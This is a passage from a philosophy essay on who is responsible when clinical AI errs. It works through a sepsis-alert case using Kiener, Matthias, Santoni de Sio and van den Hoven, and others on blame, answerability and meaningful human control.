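This reply exposes a weakness in the sceptical argument, because a doctor who trusts a patient's life to a program she downloaded that morning is careless even if she couldn't have known its answer was wrong. Matthias allows for this when he writes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a lift that learns without properly advertising its dangers. Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, agrees that military commanders can deserve blame for using autonomous weapons without adequate precautions.

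The sepsis alert's record determines whether relying on it was careless. Suppose that 300 of every 1,000 patients it flags have sepsis, and treating them at once instead of waiting for the cultures saves 12 lives. Suppose also that the antibiotics seriously injure 2 of the other 700. The man with the new hip is one of those 2, but treating him was still reasonable, because treating everyone the software flags saves more people than it seriously injures.

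If only 30 of the 1,000 had sepsis, the same rates would give about 1 life saved and 3 serious injuries. If *p* is the share of alerts that are right, treating at once saves a life in 0.04*p* of cases and causes a serious injury in about 0.0029 × (1 − *p*). If a death and a serious injury count as equally bad, the policy does more harm than good when fewer than one in 15 alerts are right.

Matthias would object, because he says in a footnote that a statistic, such as the share of lifts that run close to their optimum, is no guarantee against errors and therefore doesn't help settle who is responsible. He is right that the doctor can't use the statistic to identify which alerts are false, but it can show whether she was careless to follow them, which determines whether she deserves blame.

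But she may have no such figure. Hospitals can adopt software without anyone having established how well it works for them, as happened with the widely used model that missed 67 per cent of sepsis patients. Her own experience can't fill the gap. If she has followed 20 alerts and 2 were right, the true rate could plausibly be anything from about 1 to 32 per cent, which is too wide a range to tell her whether she has good reason to follow the next one.

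In this case the hospital also imposed the software. The managers who bought it decided that the staff would rely on it, and the doctor decided only whether to make an exception for this patient. If the managers had no evidence that it worked, the doctor has an excuse, but they don't, because they could have run it silently for a few months and compared its alerts with what happened to the patients before requiring doctors to follow it.

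Responsibility for relying on a machine's judgment therefore belongs to whoever had a real choice about it. But that may be a committee of twelve, each of whom can say that the others also approved, and the patient's family might never learn their names.

### Accepting responsibility without fault

One way around that difficulty is for someone to volunteer to take responsibility. Ministers sometimes resign over mistakes in their departments that they knew nothing about, and people tend to think better of them for it. Kiener reports that Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens would apply this idea to autonomous weapons by having a senior commander agree in advance to accept blame and punishment for whatever the weapons do.

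Kiener thinks this can't work. If the commander was at fault, she deserves blame whether or not she agreed to accept it. If she wasn't, her agreement doesn't make blame appropriate, just as announcing that you deserve to be hated doesn't make you deserve it.

He argues that a person can nonetheless take on a duty to *answer* for the harm. She would owe the victims an explanation, and perhaps an apology, continued concern for their recovery and steps to prevent a repeat. He models this duty on a promise. A friend who promises to help you move house gives you more than a vague hope of help, because he now owes you his help and you can decide whether to release him. Similarly, a harmed patient may want somebody to owe him an explanation rather than offer one as a favour.

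David Enoch had developed a similar view from the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. Enoch argues that the driver isn't responsible straight after the accident but can, and should, take responsibility for it. The driver can't take responsibility for the movements of the planets, because they have nothing to do with what he did. Kiener similarly allows only people involved in developing or using a system to answer for the harm it causes, since victims might take a stranger's apology as an insult.

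In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener goes further, arguing that the driver is answerable even if he never volunteers. On this view, anyone who helps to cause a harm that she had a duty to guard against owes the victims an answer, however careful she was. In the sepsis case, this would include the doctor, the managers, the engineers and the people who tested the software. So Kiener thinks AI produces too many responsible people, rather than too few. The patient can't realistically question them all, and it would be unfair to pick one arbitrarily. If one of them volunteers to answer, this unfairness doesn't arise, because the others haven't singled her out.

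This gives the patient somebody to talk to, but it doesn't improve the next decision. The "answer" can be as brief as Kiener's example for the lorry driver: "I did my best, but I failed, and that failure was beyond my control". The doctor could truthfully say the same after every false alarm. She can't change the threshold at which the software raises an alert, and she may not find out whether anyone else has.

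Kiener's earlier paper gives two tests for who should step forward, which are how close a person was to the harm and how important her contribution was. The doctor was much closer, since she gave the order. But the hospital's medical director could find out why the software flagged this patient, tell the family, and suspend the alert if necessary. The director's answer is worth more than the doctor's because she can do something about the problem.

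Kiener suggests making this duty a condition of certain roles, since volunteers may not come forward, but the choice of roles matters. If a hospital imposed the duty on junior doctors, it could easily create a moral crumple zone, because the public may not distinguish between explaining a mistake and being to blame for it. Imposing it on the person who chooses the software would be fairer.

Lawyers could discourage either of them from apologising. In England an apology isn't by itself an admission of negligence. Many American states protect expressions of sympathy but not admissions of fault, so the fuller apology that a family wants may be riskier to give.

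### Control over the whole system

The sceptic looks for control in the wrong place, according to Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, two philosophers who published an influential account of "meaningful human control" in 2018. The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. They argue that people can control a system without approving each of its decisions, provided that it meets two conditions:

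- *Tracking*: the system responds to the reasons that matter to the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
- *Tracing*: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and understands that others may properly hold her responsible for its effects.

Suppose the sepsis software learned that patients who have blood tests in the middle of the night are often seriously ill. It might then flag patients because a doctor was already worried about them. It would look accurate but add nothing, and it would fail the tracking condition because it was responding to the doctor's suspicion rather than the patient's infection. It would fail the tracing condition if the engineers who understood the model had never seen the ward, and the hospital managers who knew the ward were unaware of the model's weaknesses.

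This account improves on asking a tired doctor to supervise a program at three in the morning, because it focuses on decisions that people make in advance, with time to think and access to data. It also explains what was wrong at Three Mile Island, where the operators could work the controls but nobody had given them reliable information about the reactor's condition.

Critics say the idea of "meaningful human control" is vague. Green, citing the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, notes that it has wide support in the weapons debate but no agreed meaning. None of the policies he surveyed defines "meaningful" oversight either. An organisation could satisfy the tracing condition on paper by naming someone on a chart and sending them on a half-day course.

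The hospital could make the conditions more precise. It could check tracking by comparing alerts for patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis with alerts for patients whom nobody suspected. It could check tracing by asking the person in charge how often the alert is wrong on each ward and whether she has the power to turn it off immediately. Green's institutional oversight would require much the same evidence, so his criticism applies to versions of the idea without such checks, not to this one.

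Someone can have good control over the system without controlling each judgment. A hospital that passed both checks would still treat some healthy people for sepsis. The medical director would be responsible for deciding that the errors were worth accepting, but she couldn't have prevented the error that injured this man without giving up the alerts that saved others.

### Whether a gap would be bad

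Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. In a reply to Matthias published online in 2020, he argues that holding people responsible is a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology. The sepsis case partly supports him, since the patient can ask several people for explanations. But if all of them were careful, none of them deserves blame, however flexible the practice is.

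People may not need to stay responsible for judgments they could not check. *Are We Heading Towards a Post-Responsibility Era?* (2022), from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, asks what would be so bad about a future with much less human responsibility. Part of the answer is that people often want to blame or punish someone after a harm. The philosopher John Danaher drew attention to this desire in 2016 when he warned that robots could cause harm for which nobody deserved punishment. But in 2022 he argued that some such gaps in responsibility are welcome.

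Danaher is discussing tragic choices, in which every option wrongs or fails somebody. Suppose the software flags two patients and the intensive care unit has only one bed. A doctor who chooses between them may feel guilty for years, even if she chooses well. Letting a machine decide could spare her that guilt, but only if people accept that nobody has to take full responsibility for the choice.

That is a humane thought, and doctors who have had to ration treatment might welcome it. But somebody has to decide how the machine ranks patients, for example whether it favours the younger patient or the one who arrived first. The tragic choice then belongs to the people who set those rules. They don't have to make it at the bedside, but they should still have to defend it. The man with the new hip was harmed by an error, not by a tragic choice between patients. A responsibility gap that makes errors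 easier to live with might also make people less interested in reducing them.

Kiener distinguishes a responsibility gap from a mere absence of responsibility. A gap requires both that responsibility is missing and that something is lost without it. Nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, but this isn't a gap because nobody needs to be. If everyone behaved carefully, the injured man loses a target for his anger, which is painful but not a wrong. He does lose something important if nobody will tell him why he received the drug or pay for his care.

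### Who answers for the sepsis alert

In every version of the case, the doctor, the hospital and the maker helped to cause the injury and can reasonably be asked to explain their part in it, but blame and liability depend on the details.

| What the investigation finds | Who deserves blame | Who probably pays |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor didn't examine the patient or check his recorded allergies, and either would have changed her decision | The doctor | Her employer, in most cases |
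| The hospital required doctors to follow an alert it had never tested, and testing would have exposed it as unreliable | The managers who required it | The hospital |
| The maker exaggerated the alert's accuracy, and the hospital reasonably believed it | The people at the maker responsible for the claim | The maker |
| The alert was well tested and worth following, and everyone used it carefully | Nobody | Possibly nobody, unless the law provides compensation without fault |

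The sceptic is right about the doctor in all but the first of these findings. She doesn't deserve blame for an error she couldn't detect in software that somebody else told her to use, even though she signed the order. She can still explain what she saw at the bedside and why she acted before the cultures came back, because she doesn't need to understand the software to explain her own conduct.

The hospital has more to explain, because it chose the alert and holds any records of how often the alert was right. If it kept no such records, it can't show that the policy that led to the injury saved other patients. The family would then have good reason to blame the hospital, which could have checked the decision even though the doctor could not.
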